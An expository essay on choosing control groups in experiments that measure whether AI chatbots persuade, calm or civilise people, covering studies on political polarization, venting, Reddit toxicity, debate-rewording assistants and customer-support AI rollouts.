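*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) compared a persuasive chatbot with one that discussed the same topic without trying to change people's minds. In the first experiment, 811 Americans rated their opinion of US support for Ukraine on a seven-point scale and then talked to one of the chatbots for up to six minutes. The persuasive chatbot tried to move them towards the midpoint, which meant keeping support at its current level. It reduced their average distance from the midpoint by 0.39 points more than the other chatbot did, and an effect remained about a month later.

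Walter explains that with a waiting period or an unrelated chat as the control, any change could have come from either the persuasion or just thinking about Ukraine. His control rules out the second explanation. But it was not entirely neutral, because he instructed the chatbot to validate participants' opinions and leave them more confident. If this hardened anyone's position, part of the 0.39 is due to the control chatbot. The gap between liberals and conservatives did not change in the control group, so any hardening was probably slight.

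The instruction would matter more in a study of anger. Validation seems to have calmed Li and Shih's participants a little, so comparing against a control chatbot that also validates people would subtract some of the calming the study was meant to measure. A control that only asks people to go over their grievance might keep them angry, and then almost any other chatbot would look calming by comparison.

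Researchers can narrow the difference between the arms further by removing a single ingredient. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues told one version of the AI to persuade people without using evidence or reasoning. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 when the AI could use both, so the facts appear to account for most of the drop. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a study of a stress-management chatbot informed by wearable devices, has a control chatbot that lacks the physiological data but still offers empathy and exercises from an established therapy. That comparison can show whether the wearable data add anything, though the chatbot might be very helpful even if they don't.

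### Text, human partners and journals

Walter's second experiment, with 838 people, tested whether conversation is necessary, using the subject of immigration. Some participants talked to a persuasive AI, some talked to another participant who could earn a dollar by moving them towards the midpoint, and some read a page of arguments. All three sources started from the same list of arguments. Walter found no significant difference between the three groups' final positions, although participants enjoyed the AI conversation most.

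Walter also reports that all three reduced polarization by roughly 10 percentage points, but this is a before-and-after result, since every group received some form of persuasion. Regression to the mean could have contributed to the drop, because he excluded everyone who had initially chosen the midpoint, 4. Some people with moderate views will have chosen 3 or 5 the first time and 4 the second, and the sample had nobody who started at 4 and could offset them by moving outwards. In the first experiment, this would have happened in both groups and cancelled out.

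The persuaders also moved towards the midpoint, from an average distance of 1.87 to 1.75, and their movement did not differ significantly from that of the people they were trying to persuade. Arguing for moderation may have changed their minds, or the exclusion may have produced the shift, and the experiment has no group that could show which.

Using a human partner as the comparison also changes more than who is replying. The AI conversations contained a median of five arguments, compared with three in the human conversations. Participants who knew they were about to talk to a person felt differently about their opponents before the conversation began. In a study of anger, this would bias the baseline anger score, so researchers should measure it before participants learn which arm they are in.

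Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional support through AI*, better isolated the effect of the partner's identity. They gave 279 people similar AI-written replies to their venting, lightly edited for one group to pass as a human's. Stress and loneliness improved by similar amounts in both groups. Li and Shih found an advantage for the human label, but they measured anger, which may explain the different results.

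For anger, the most direct comparison with a non-conversational activity comes from *AI as your ally* (Hu, Chua and colleagues, 2025). In it, 150 students vented to an AI chatbot in one 10-minute session and wrote a journal entry in another. The chatbot was Snapchat's My AI and the journal was a Word document, according to Singapore Management University's *When No One's Around to Listen*. The sessions were in random order, a week apart, according to Dolan's *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests* (2024). Students reported less anger, frustration and fear after the chatbot than after the journal. Sadness, stress, loneliness and perceived social support did not differ significantly.

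Every student used both the chatbot and the journal, so differences in temperament largely cancel out. The two activities also match in time spent, attention to the event and the effort of putting it into words. Any remaining difference in outcome mainly reflects the effect of getting a reply, along with any expectations about the chatbot.

The result could still mean either that the chatbot calmed the students or that journaling kept them angry by making them relive the event. Both accounts of the procedure describe measurements only after each session, so "reduced" here means lower than after journaling. A third session in which the students sat quietly would have helped distinguish these explanations.

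*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people were happier after talking to a chatbot than after journaling, and that the advantage was largest for negative topics. But the conversations lasted about five minutes each and the journal entries one minute, so time spent on the topic could explain some of the difference.

### Matching the arm to the question

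| Comparison arm | What it holds constant | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys only | Passage of time, regression to the mean, repeated questions | Does the whole package beat no conversation? | Menzel and colleagues |
| AI chat on an unrelated topic | The above, plus the experience of chatting with an AI | Does discussing this problem add anything to a chat? | Costello and colleagues; Luettgau and colleagues |
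| Neutral AI chat on the same topic | The above, plus time and thought given to the topic | Does the AI's particular approach add anything? | Walter, first experiment |
| Static text | Time and the arguments available | Does an interactive, tailored exchange add anything? | Walter, second experiment |
| Human partner | Time, topic and live conversation | Is the AI better or worse than a person? | Walter, second experiment |
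| Journaling | Time, topic and putting it into words | Does getting a reply add anything? | Hu, Chua and colleagues |

The arms lower in the table are not always better comparisons. A company whose customers would otherwise wait in a queue needs to know how the AI compares with waiting. Distraction and attention are then part of the benefit, and subtracting them would undervalue the AI. A company that already has a polite chatbot and is considering a more elaborate one should compare it with the polite chatbot. The first company could use overit's 5.36 points, but the second would learn almost nothing from them, because a sympathetic chatbot with no theory of beliefs might have achieved the same result.

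A trial can answer both questions by including more than one comparison arm. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot study with Afghan women, assigned participants to GPT-4, a supportive listener or a waiting list. Comparing GPT-4 with the waiting list estimates its whole effect, and comparing it with the listener estimates what it adds to being heard. But the second difference is likely to be smaller, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. The pilot had about 20 people in each chat group, so the margin of error for the difference between those groups is roughly 0.6 standard deviations either way, nearly as large as overit's seven-day effect. If half of overit's advantage came from attention and expectation, a trial comparing it with a merely supportive chatbot would need around 1,000 participants to be as informative as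 the original was with 254.

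## Reddit users who sounded sorry and did not change

Most of the studies so far asked people how they felt, but Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, looked at what people did. They offered a chatbot conversation to Reddit users who had just posted something toxic, then followed the users' comments for four weeks. Many users sounded thoughtful or sorry while they talked to the chatbot, but the experiment found no sign that they then behaved better than users who had no conversation.

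### Five chatbots in two waves

The moderators of seven Reddit communities, including r/aww and r/india, gave the researchers access to their logs of removed comments. Users qualified if they had a removed comment that scored at least 0.7 on Perspective, a program that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. The threshold was 0.85 for comments that a filter had removed automatically. A bot invited 7,393 such users, and 893 agreed to take part without pay. Software randomly assigned 553 of them to a chatbot. The other 340 were told only that the bot would write to them if they were chosen, and it did not contact them again.

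The first wave ran from August to December 2023. The chatbot quoted the removed comment and asked why the user had written it. One version then explained why the comment was inappropriate, another told stories about the harm toxic comments do, and a third appealed to the community's norms and rules. Many users became defensive or found the chatbot condescending.

For the second wave, from December 2023 to April 2024, Foote and colleagues instructed the chatbot to be casual and to avoid dwelling on specific comments. One version opened by asking what makes an online conversation productive, and the other asked whether the user had ever behaved online in ways they weren't proud of. Both waves used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results may not hold for later models. Conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each side.

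The researchers compared the number and toxicity of each user's comments in the four weeks before and after the comment's removal. They also recorded whether moderators removed another of the user's comments in the four weeks after and, in wave 2, whether Reddit suspended the account.

### Better conversations, similar behaviour

Foote and colleagues labelled every conversation in which the user answered the opening question. The "reflective" label covered people who examined their own behaviour, whether or not they regretted it. One user who knew they were toxic and was untroubled by it told the chatbot that they "enjoy being able to vent out vitriol". Others were repentant, including one who found the chat cathartic and promised to spread less toxicity.

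The table shows the transcripts alongside the behaviour. The effects compare everyone assigned to a chatbot with the control group, and 95 percent confidence intervals are in brackets.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to a chatbot / to no conversation | 305 / 91 | 248 / 249 |
| Reflective conversations | 12% | 34% |
| Hostile conversations | 29% | 11% |
| Control group with another comment removed (model estimate) | 70% | 58% |
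| Effect on having another comment removed, in percentage points | −2 (−13 to +8) | 0 (−8 to +9) |
| Effect on average toxicity, in standard deviations | −0.09 (−0.32 to +0.15) | +0.05 (−0.13 to +0.22) |
| Effect on suspension, in percentage points | not measured | −1 (−6 to +5) |

No outcome differed significantly from the control group in either wave, whether the researchers analysed the chatbots separately or together. This does not rule out an effect. At the favourable end of the wave 1 interval, the chatbots would have cut the share of people with another removed comment from 70 to 57 percent, a reduction of nearly a fifth. In wave 2, the best case is a cut from 58 to 50 percent, or about a seventh. Moderators might well want a benefit of that size from a tool that takes them little effort.

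The wave 2 interval excludes the most hopeful reading of the transcripts, that the chatbot reformed everyone who had a reflective conversation. About a quarter of the people assigned to a chatbot in that wave had one. If 58 percent of them would otherwise have had another comment removed, as in the control group, reforming them all would have lowered the overall rate by about 15 points, well outside the interval. Reforming only half of them would have lowered it by about 7 points, which the experiment cannot rule out.

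The researchers planned about 2,000 conversations, according to Communitydata.science's *Chatbot study consent*, which appears to be the consent page for this project. With that many, and a proportionally larger control group, the intervals would have been roughly half as wide.

### A sample caught at a bad moment

People entered this experiment because of a comment they had just posted, and for many of them it was probably out of character. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) reports that among accounts that ever post a toxic comment, only about 3 percent of comments are toxic. At that rate, a user whose latest comment was toxic will probably post a harmless one next. The people in the experiment may have posted toxic comments more often, and such comments may come in bursts. Even so, if a platform compared the comment that triggered a chat with the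 user's first comment afterwards, it would see a large improvement that was mostly regression to the mean.

Averaging over four weeks weakens regression to the mean, because a month of comments includes good moments as well as bad ones. In the control groups, average toxicity fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The number of comments control users posted in the community where they had offended fell further, by about half a standard deviation in wave 1. The chatbot users' activity fell by a similar amount. Without a control group, a researcher might have concluded that the chatbot had taught people to hold back or had driven them away.

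The moderators had also acted before the chatbot did. In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) studied the effect of removing comments in ChangeMyView, a Reddit community for debating opinions. They explain that a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the removal from the circumstances that led someone to post the comment. Because moderators often took hours to remove a comment, and some users kept posting in the meantime, the researchers could compare users whose offending comment had already been removed with users whose comment was still up. Removal reduced rule-breaking in the short term, but they found no evidence that it made users' language less toxic.

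The control group in Foote and colleagues' experiment accounts for both regression and removal, because its members, like the chatbot users, had lost a toxic comment and agreed to talk to a bot. They had also received the invitation, which in wave 1 said that an algorithm had flagged their comment as toxic. If reading that sobered them, the comparison subtracts that effect too. The experiment therefore measures the added effect of a conversation on people who have already lost a comment and accepted an invitation to discuss their behaviour.

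### Easier people produce better transcripts

An evaluator with only the transcripts would have no control group, because people who never talk to a chatbot leave no transcript. The obvious comparison would be between the two waves, and the second set of chatbots would look far better, because reflection nearly tripled and hostility fell by more than half. Foote and colleagues conclude that the less confrontational approach was much more successful.

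But the researchers did not randomly assign people to waves, and they changed the invitation as well as the chatbot. The first invitation mentioned the user's removed comment, and 20 percent accepted. The second asked about their behaviour on Reddit in general, and only 9 percent accepted. The next table estimates the outcomes per 1,000 people invited if everyone who accepted had been assigned to a chatbot.

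| Per 1,000 people invited | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 198 | 92 |
| Answered the chatbot's first question | 177 | 69 |
| Had a reflective conversation | 21 | 23 |
| Had a hostile conversation | 51 | 8 |

The number of reflective conversations is almost the same. The second invitation may not have attracted people who would have argued with any chatbot, leaving a more thoughtful group. The new instructions may also have helped, and so may the new opening questions, since it is hard to answer a question about what you aren't proud of without reflecting a little. The transcripts cannot show how much each of these changes contributed.

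There is some direct evidence that temperament affected the conversations. People whose comments had been more toxic in the four weeks before removal were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot. Foote and colleagues report that moving from one standard deviation below average toxicity to one above it raised the predicted probability of hostility by 0.801, or 80 percentage points. Their regression results don't support a figure that large, because the coefficient is 0.321 for a full unit of toxicity, and even going from the lowest possible score to the highest would add only 32 points. The 0.801 appears to be the same coefficient rescaled, and converting it back gives a rise of 7 or 8 points. A rise of that size matters when about 22 percent of the labelled conversations were hostile, but past toxicity and the user's community together explained less than 5 percent of the variation in hostility.

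The evidence on reflection is weaker. People with a more toxic record were less likely to reflect, but the difference was not statistically significant. The community they came from was a better predictor. Users from r/tifu, where people confess their blunders, were about 10 points more likely to reflect than users from r/aww.

Suppose that none of the chatbots changed anyone's behaviour. Mild-tempered users would still be polite, and users who habitually insult people would still insult the chatbot. An evaluator who counted polite conversations as successes would then be crediting each chatbot for its users' temperament, and a chatbot that attracted milder users would score higher without having calmed anyone.

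A good conversation did not predict better behaviour afterwards. In wave 1, people who had reflected were 13 points more likely than other chatbot users to have another comment removed (interval −5 to +30). In wave 2, they were 2 points less likely (interval −19 to +16). Neither reflection nor hostility significantly predicted a change in toxicity. The intervals are too wide to show that conversation quality is irrelevant, but these results give no reason to use it as a substitute for measuring behaviour.

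### Why the remorse may not have carried over

Foote and colleagues suggest that some users may have said what they thought the researchers or the chatbot wanted to hear. The consent page from Communitydata.science says that the researchers would collect both the conversation and the user's public Reddit activity, so people had a reason to present themselves well. This could explain why many users reflected on their behaviour but few changed it. It fits less well with the many users who were openly hostile or defended their toxicity. Other users may have meant what they said and then failed to act on it, which would look the same in the transcripts. Several already knew that their behaviour was wrong, so a chatbot that helped them recognise this would have added little.

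The researchers find another explanation more convincing: the people who had good conversations may have rarely offended anyway, so they had little room to improve. The low rate of toxic comments across Reddit makes this plausible for average toxicity. It is less plausible for removed comments, because more than half of each control group had another comment removed within four weeks. Moderators remove comments for reasons other than toxicity, but that rate clearly had room to fall. If reflective users were mostly rare offenders, they should also have had fewer comments removed afterwards than other users, but the results do not show this.

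The measures may also have missed real changes. Perspective reacts strongly to swearing. In a random sample of ten qualifying comments, a joke that contained a swear word but insulted nobody scored 0.91, while a tirade against someone's parents scored 0.86. Some participants may therefore not have been angry, and some of their later "toxic" comments may have been harmless. Such errors make a true effect harder to detect. The researchers also did not measure kinder behaviour, such as apologising.

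The four-week follow-up could also have hidden a brief improvement. If a conversation halved someone's toxicity for only two days, their four-week average would fall by less than 4 percent. A brief effect seems plausible, since several users said they were rude only to people who had been rude first, and someone who leaves a conversation calm can still lose their temper at the next provocation. The four weeks also began when the moderators removed the comment, not when the chat took place, so they include a few days before the chatbot could have had any effect.

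Another possibility is that the chatbots helped some people and made others worse. Foote and colleagues doubt this, because people with good and bad conversations did not differ significantly in how their behaviour changed. That comparison is a weak test because it doesn't show how each group would have behaved without a chatbot, and people could have been helped or harmed whether their conversations were good or bad.

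Finally, about 11 percent of the people assigned to a chatbot in wave 1 and 25 percent in wave 2 never answered its first question. Foote and colleagues rightly kept them in the main analysis, avoiding the bias that Li and Shih risked by dropping participants from only some of their groups. But including them dilutes any effect on the people who did answer. Au-Yeung and Liu (2025), in *Timely Feedback and Toxic Communication*, plan to deal with a similar problem in a trial of reminders sent to people who post toxic messages. They will estimate the effect on everyone assigned a reminder and, separately, the effect on those who received or engaged with it.

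For the Reddit experiment, the second estimate, the effect on people who answered, is roughly the overall effect divided by the share who answered. This assumes that the opening message had no effect on people who ignored it and that nobody in the control group talked to the chatbot. *Reddit Conversation Laboratory* (Foote, Bitsikokos and colleagues, 2026) describes the software, which was designed to prevent such control-group conversations. The largest benefit compatible with the data then rises from 13 to 15 points in wave 1 and from 8 to 11 points in wave 2, so people who never answered account for only a small part of the uncertainty.

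Very short conversations could matter more, because many users who replied stopped soon afterward. If only the longer half of the conversations could have had any effect, the wave 2 data would be consistent with a benefit of up to 16 points for the people in that half.

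## Gun-control debates in which only one side had an AI assistant

An AI system can also affect a counterpart it never talks to, by changing what another person writes to them. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues tested this in October 2022 by pairing 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws. In about two-thirds of the pairs, one person had an assistant that used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to suggest more considerate wording. That person's partner, who had no assistant, rated the conversation slightly better than people in unassisted pairs did and was slightly more willing to respect opponents.

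### How a debate worked

Participants first said whether gun laws should be stricter, less strict or stay as they were. Software paired people who wanted stricter laws with people who gave either of the other answers, then randomly assigned each pair to have an assistant or not. The analysis covers 530 people from unassisted pairs, 521 who had the assistant, and 523 whose partner had it.

In every other turn, the software held back the assisted person's first message of more than four words and suggested three alternatives. One began by restating the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate, and one was more polite. A person who had typed "Not true. We still check backgrounds" might see "Actually, I think that our background checks are pretty thorough." They could send an alternative, edit one first, or send their original message. People accepted a suggestion on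 1,798 of 2,742 occasions, about two-thirds, and edited one nine times. The chat was due to end after four rounds of suggestions, or at the equivalent point in an unassisted pair.

### What the design holds constant

The comparison is between the 523 partners of people who had the assistant and the 530 people in unassisted pairs. Both groups argued about guns with a human opponent and expected to do so for the same length of time, so any relief from voicing an opinion should be about equal in both, as should any cooling off. Temperament should also be about equal, because random assignment took place after matching, and only chance could have given the assisted people more easygoing partners.

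Fixing the topic reduces random variation between conversations, although random assignment would have balanced the topics anyway. A fixed topic also makes it harder for the assistant to succeed by steering people towards an easier subject. Argyle and colleagues checked for such steering by sorting messages into themes such as background checks and school safety. The rewordings covered the same themes as the originals, in nearly the same proportions.

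Asking the partner is a cleaner test than asking the person who had the assistant. The assisted person sat through a tutorial and had messages repeatedly interrupted, which could make the chat seem worse or more interesting, whereas the partner saw only the messages. The consent form told everyone that some participants might receive suggestions but did not mention AI, so partners had little reason to react to an AI label the way Li and Shih's participants may have. People who had the assistant did not rate their conversations any better than people in unassisted pairs did, so surveying only the tool's users would have missed the improvement.

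The experiment compares AI-assisted arguments with ordinary ones, which may themselves leave people more hostile than before. Nobody was randomly assigned to have no conversation. However, about a quarter of recruits found no match after some five minutes and went straight to the closing survey. Their answers could give a rough idea of how people feel about opponents when they haven't just argued with one. The comparison would be imperfect because people on the more numerous side of the gun debate were less likely to find a match.

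### Effects on the partner

Argyle and colleagues measured conversation quality with questions such as whether participants felt heard and understood. They measured democratic reciprocity, the willingness to grant opponents the respect one wants for oneself, with questions about people who disagree on gun laws in general. In chats that lasted long enough for at least one AI suggestion, assisted participants' partners scored 4 percentage points higher on quality and 2.5 points higher on reciprocity than people in unassisted chats of similar length. In full-length chats, the difference in reciprocity was about 6 points.

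*AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), an earlier preprint on the same experiment, reported averages and standard deviations from which approximate confidence intervals can be calculated. The table shows partners' scores minus those of people in unassisted pairs, on scales from 0 to 100, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. The preprint's indices differ slightly from those in the published article. Its divisiveness index combines questions much like those on reciprocity, scored in the opposite direction, with ratings of how warmly people feel towards each side.

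| Partner's answer | Everyone assigned | At least one suggestion | Full-length chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation quality | +2 (0 to +4) | +4 (+2 to +6) | +3 (0 to +6) |
| Felt heard | +5 (+1 to +9) | +7 (+3 to +11) | +5 (0 to +10) |
| Chat was not stressful | 0 (−3 to +3) | 0 (−3 to +3) | +3 (−1 to +7) |
| Divisiveness | −2 (−4 to 0) | −3 (−5 to −1) | −7 (−10 to −4) |

For the published 2.5-point effect on reciprocity, an interval of similar width would run from just above zero to nearly 5 points. The effect on feeling heard is the most convincing because it is clear even when the analysis includes everyone assigned. It is also the effect the suggestions were meant to produce. But Argyle and colleagues found no evidence that any of the effects had lasted when they surveyed participants again nearly three months later, with 80 percent responding.

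The assistant did not appear to change anyone's opinion about gun laws. Views moved a little on average, but no more in assisted pairs than in unassisted ones. Argyle and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that an AI can improve a political conversation without manipulating people's views. The preprint's measure only partly supports this. It is the absolute difference between a person's answers before and after the chat, which shows how far each person moved but not in which direction. If the assistant had pushed people towards one side without making them move further overall, this measure would not have detected it. The absolute difference is also above zero whenever people answer slightly inconsistently, so some of the movement in both groups may not have been a change of mind.

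### People who left before the end

Only 44 percent of participants were in chats that ran to full length, and people who stay in a conversation tend to be the ones enjoying it. In unassisted pairs, the average quality score was 71 for everyone and 77 for those in full-length chats. Partners in full-length assisted chats averaged 80. Someone who compared these partners with all the unassisted participants would credit the assistant with 9 points, although 6 of those points also separate full-length chats from the overall average when no AI is involved.

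Argyle and colleagues avoid this error by comparing chats of equal length. This comparison is fair if the assistant did not influence who stayed. They found no difference between the average number of suggestions that assisted pairs reached and the average number that unassisted pairs would have reached. But differences at separate stages can cancel out in an average. Based on the published group sizes, about 10 percent of people in unassisted pairs left before the point of a first suggestion, compared with 14 percent in assisted pairs. More of the assisted pairs then reached a second suggestion, which offset the early gap in the average. That gap may be due to chance, or the tutorial may have kept pairs waiting until the less patient ones gave up.

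This affects the 4-point result for conversation quality, which leaves out people who left early. The comparison of everyone assigned avoids this problem and gives about 2 points. Dividing that by the 86 percent who stayed, the same adjustment as for the Reddit users who answered the chatbot, gives a little over 2. The preprint's version, which uses a statistical model, gives 3. These figures are imprecise because the averages are rounded to whole points, but some of the 4 points may reflect who stayed. The finding that the effect on reciprocity grows in longer chats depends on the same assumption, with more than half the sample excluded.

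### Two people in one conversation

The two members of a pair are not independent observations, since one insult can spoil the chat for both. Treating them as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow. In this experiment the problem is limited to the unassisted group, because each assisted pair contributes only one partner to the comparison.

If the two members of each unassisted pair had given identical ratings, 530 people would have provided only as much information as 265. The interval for conversation quality after at least one suggestion would then have widened from 2–6 points to about 1–7, which still excludes zero. Real pairs will have agreed much less than that. In the preprint's models of exposure, accounting for the pairing changed p-values (the probability of a result at least this large if the assistant had no effect) by no more than 0.01.

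### The assistant and the person using it

The experiment measures the effect of offering suggestions to people who then decide what to send. They turned down about a third of the suggestions, perhaps because those sounded insincere or missed the point. If the software had sent its rewordings automatically, partners would have received the bad ones, but also some good ones that the people with the assistant were too annoyed to use, so the effect could have been smaller or larger. The same difficulty arises with AI help for support agents.

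The suggestions may also have worked by making people stop and think. Someone who sees three politer versions of their message might soften the next one unprompted. Argyle and colleagues looked for this in the preprint by scoring messages for toxicity with Perspective, the program that Foote and colleagues used on Reddit comments. In assisted pairs, messages after the first suggestion were less toxic than those before it, even when they left out the accepted rewordings. In unassisted pairs, toxicity did not change significantly.

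That is weak evidence of a lasting change in tone. Leaving out accepted rewordings also leaves out the times people felt their own words needed improving, and those may have been their harshest messages. The researchers removed nothing comparable from the unassisted chats. There were also about twice as many assisted pairs, so a change of the same size would reach statistical significance more easily among them. A third arm, in which the software held back the same messages and asked only whether the person still wanted to send them, could separate the value of the AI's wording from that of the pause.

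### Feeling heard and being calm

Feeling heard does not rule out anger. The question closest to distress asked whether the conversation had been stressful, and the assistant made no detectable difference to the answers overall. The closest measure of hostility was coldness towards opponents, based on ratings of warmth. Partners scored 2 points lower on it than people in unassisted pairs, with an interval from 6 lower to 2 higher. In full-length chats, they scored 8 points lower. The closing survey also asked about participants' emotional state, but the preprint includes no analysis of those answers.

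Most participants may not have been very angry to begin with. According to the preprint, the conversations were not very toxic by almost every measure. In Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence*, Bail, one of the researchers, says they designed the tool to make conversations more productive and less stressful from the start, not to calm people once an argument was under way. Because the debates were mild and between strangers, we can't infer from them how well the same suggestions would work on someone who is already furious.

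The experiment also has no starting score for respect or hostility, because participants answered the gun-policy questions before and after the chat but the questions about the other side only afterwards. The partners may have become friendlier towards their opponents, or the argument may have made everyone less friendly and the assistant may have reduced that effect. Bushman's punching-bag experiment left the same question open.

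### After GPT-3

No published study appears to have replicated this one-sided design with a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the effect holds for newer models. Several later experiments on political conversation have made the AI the conversation partner instead. In two experiments by Hruschka and Appel (2026), 1,035 American adults chatted with a chatbot about one of four political topics, including gun regulation. One version argued firmly against their views, another did so while asking questions and showing more acceptance, and a third talked about something unrelated. People who received counterarguments held less extreme views afterwards. These experiments are far from a replication, because the arguing versions were meant to change people's opinions, which Argyle and colleagues wanted to leave alone.

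*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican, and reports that polarization fell when the chatbot took a position people did not expect from its party. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared a writing task with talking to an AI that either tried to win an argument or looked for common ground. In all three studies, the researchers measured the attitudes of people who talked to the AI directly, so the studies cannot show whether an AI helps when a human opponent chooses which of its words to send.

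A repeat of the gun-control experiment could find a stronger or weaker effect. A newer model would probably write more natural rewordings than GPT-3 did, and people might accept more of them. But partners in 2022 had little reason to suspect that an opponent's courtesy came from a machine. According to the preprint, such tools might stop working if people knew about them and distrusted AI.

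## Customer support before and after an AI assistant arrived

Argyle and colleagues randomly chose which debaters got an AI assistant. Companies often introduce such tools in stages, as training and budgets allow. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies one of these rollouts among support agents who answer customers in online chats. Once agents had the assistant, their customers wrote in a more positive tone and asked for a manager less often. To estimate how much of this the assistant caused, the researchers compared these agents with others who did not have it yet.

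### A tool that arrived in stages

The company sells business software to small firms in the United States. Most of the 5,172 agents in the study worked in the Philippines, and a typical chat lasted 40 minutes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found regular swearing, abuse and shouting in capital letters.

The assistant runs on GPT-3. It reads the chat as it happens, suggests replies, and links to technical documents. Its developer trained it on past chats, gave extra weight to those of the best agents, and favoured replies that expressed empathy. Only the agent sees the suggestions, and agents followed 38 percent of them on average.

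Agents had to attend a three-hour training session before they could use the assistant, and only two people ran the sessions. Managers decided when each agent attended and tried not to send a whole team at once. The share of agents in an average team who had the assistant rose from about 5 percent in October 2020 to about 70 percent by January 2021.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a language model called SiEBERT to score the customer's side of each chat from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The average score was 0.14, and the assistant raised it by 0.18, with a 95 percent interval from 0.15 to 0.20. The share of chats in which the customer asked for a manager fell by 0.9 percentage points (0.5 to 1.3). The paper describes this as a decline of almost 25 percent from a baseline of about 6 percent, but 0.9 points is 15 percent of 6. The results table in a November 2024 manuscript gives an average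 of 3.8 percent, which would make the decline 23 percent. With either baseline, the assistant prevented roughly one request in every 114 chats.

The sentiment score covers everything the customer wrote, including the opening complaint, so it does not show whether people calmed down as the chat went on. The company's satisfaction survey showed no improvement, so customers may have been nicer to the agent without being happier with the service. The survey's net promoter score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not, changed by −0.1 points (−1.1 to +0.9).

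### Using the agents who were still waiting

The method is called staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose the parcel company gives its human agents an assistant in stages, and customers rate their anger from 0 to 10 at the end of each chat. The table shows the average ratings.

| Agents | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant from November | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Assistant from December | 5.6 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
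| Never get the assistant | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

Between October and November, anger fell by 1.5 points among customers of the first group of agents. It also fell by 0.5 among customers of the agents who were still waiting, perhaps because deliveries had improved. As in the trial of overit, the estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(3.5 − 5.0) − (5.1 − 5.6) = −1.0.

The agents still waiting for the assistant are the baseline for comparison. Based on their customers' scores, the first group's customers would have ended November at 4.5 without the assistant, half a point below their October score. In December, the second group gets the assistant and its customers' anger falls by 1.5 points, while anger among the remaining group's customers falls by 0.5, so the estimated effect is again −1.0.

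The first group's customers were less angry to begin with, but this does not affect the result because the method compares changes. Natural cooling-off also cancels out. If every customer cools by a point during a chat, whoever answers, all nine numbers include that point. Regression to the mean cancels out too, provided that customers contact the company at equally bad moments in every group.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply this reasoning to thousands of agents at once with a regression:

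y_it = δ_t + α_i + β·AI_it + γX_it + ε_it.

Here y_it is the outcome for agent *i* in month *t*, such as the average sentiment of that agent's customers. δ_t captures anything that affects all agents in a given month, such as tax season, and α_i captures lasting differences between agents. X_it accounts for the agent's months of experience, and ε_it is whatever remains unexplained. AI_it is 1 once the agent has the assistant and 0 before that, so β is the estimated effect of having it.

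A regression of this kind can give a wrong estimate when the effect changes over time, because it also compares agents who have just received the assistant with agents who already have it. Suppose the first group becomes better at using the assistant, so that the effect grows to 1.6 points in December and their customers finish at an anger score of 2.4 instead of 3.0. That score has then fallen by 1.1 since November. Subtracting 1.1 from the second group's fall of 1.5 gives an estimated effect of only 0.4, although the true effect on its customers is 1.0. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their productivity analysis with newer estimators that avoid such comparisons and found similar or larger effects.

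### If the waiting agents were on a different path

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the assistant, outcomes for the agents who received it would have changed by the same amount as outcomes for those still waiting. Nobody can observe whether this is true. If the first group of parcel agents had been improving anyway, and their customers would have ended November at 4.0 instead of 4.5, half of the estimated effect would not be due to the assistant.

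Managers' choices could violate this assumption. Agents who eventually got the assistant were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. The regression removes that gap if it is constant, but not if the stronger agents were also improving faster. Regression to the mean could also matter if managers sent agents for training after an unusually bad month.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made several checks:

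- They estimated effects month by month around the date each agent received the assistant. Customer sentiment improved immediately and stayed higher, while requests for a manager fell gradually.
- They used the date when the first agent in a team got the assistant to predict when the others would. This reduces the influence of managers' decisions about individuals. The effect on chat length was almost the same, and the effect on problems resolved per hour was larger.
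- They examined a pilot from August 2020, in which the company had randomly chosen about half of some 50 agents to get the assistant. The records no longer identified the control group, so they compared the 22 chosen agents with everyone else who lacked the assistant. The effects on productivity resembled those in the full rollout.
- They looked at agents with high, middling and low performance separately. If regression to the mean explained the gains, the best agents should have got worse afterwards, but productivity rose in all three groups.

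These checks mostly concern productivity, so they support the findings on customers' tone only indirectly. The immediate change in sentiment is reassuring, since a gradual trend would not usually produce a jump in the month an agent got the assistant. The decline in manager requests is harder to distinguish from an existing trend.

A company could make the assumption more credible by randomizing the order in which agents get the tool. In *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, Zhang and Narayandas tested whether agents' characteristics predicted when they got access in another staggered rollout. These characteristics should not predict the timing if the order is random.

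Even giving agents the assistant in a random order would not prevent bias if the assistant changed which customers reached which agents. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, the company sent each chat to an available agent without screening it first, so managers could not steer easy customers towards agents with the assistant. But the assistant let agents handle about 15 percent more chats an hour, so they were available more often. At busy times they would have taken a larger share of the customers who had waited longest and were probably the angriest. That would make the assistant look less calming than it was.

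Faster agents may also shorten the queue for everyone. If customers of agents who do not yet have the assistant become less angry because they wait less, the comparison subtracts this benefit, although the assistant caused it. Agents without the assistant may also pick up useful phrases or solutions from colleagues who have it, which would shrink the estimate in the same way.

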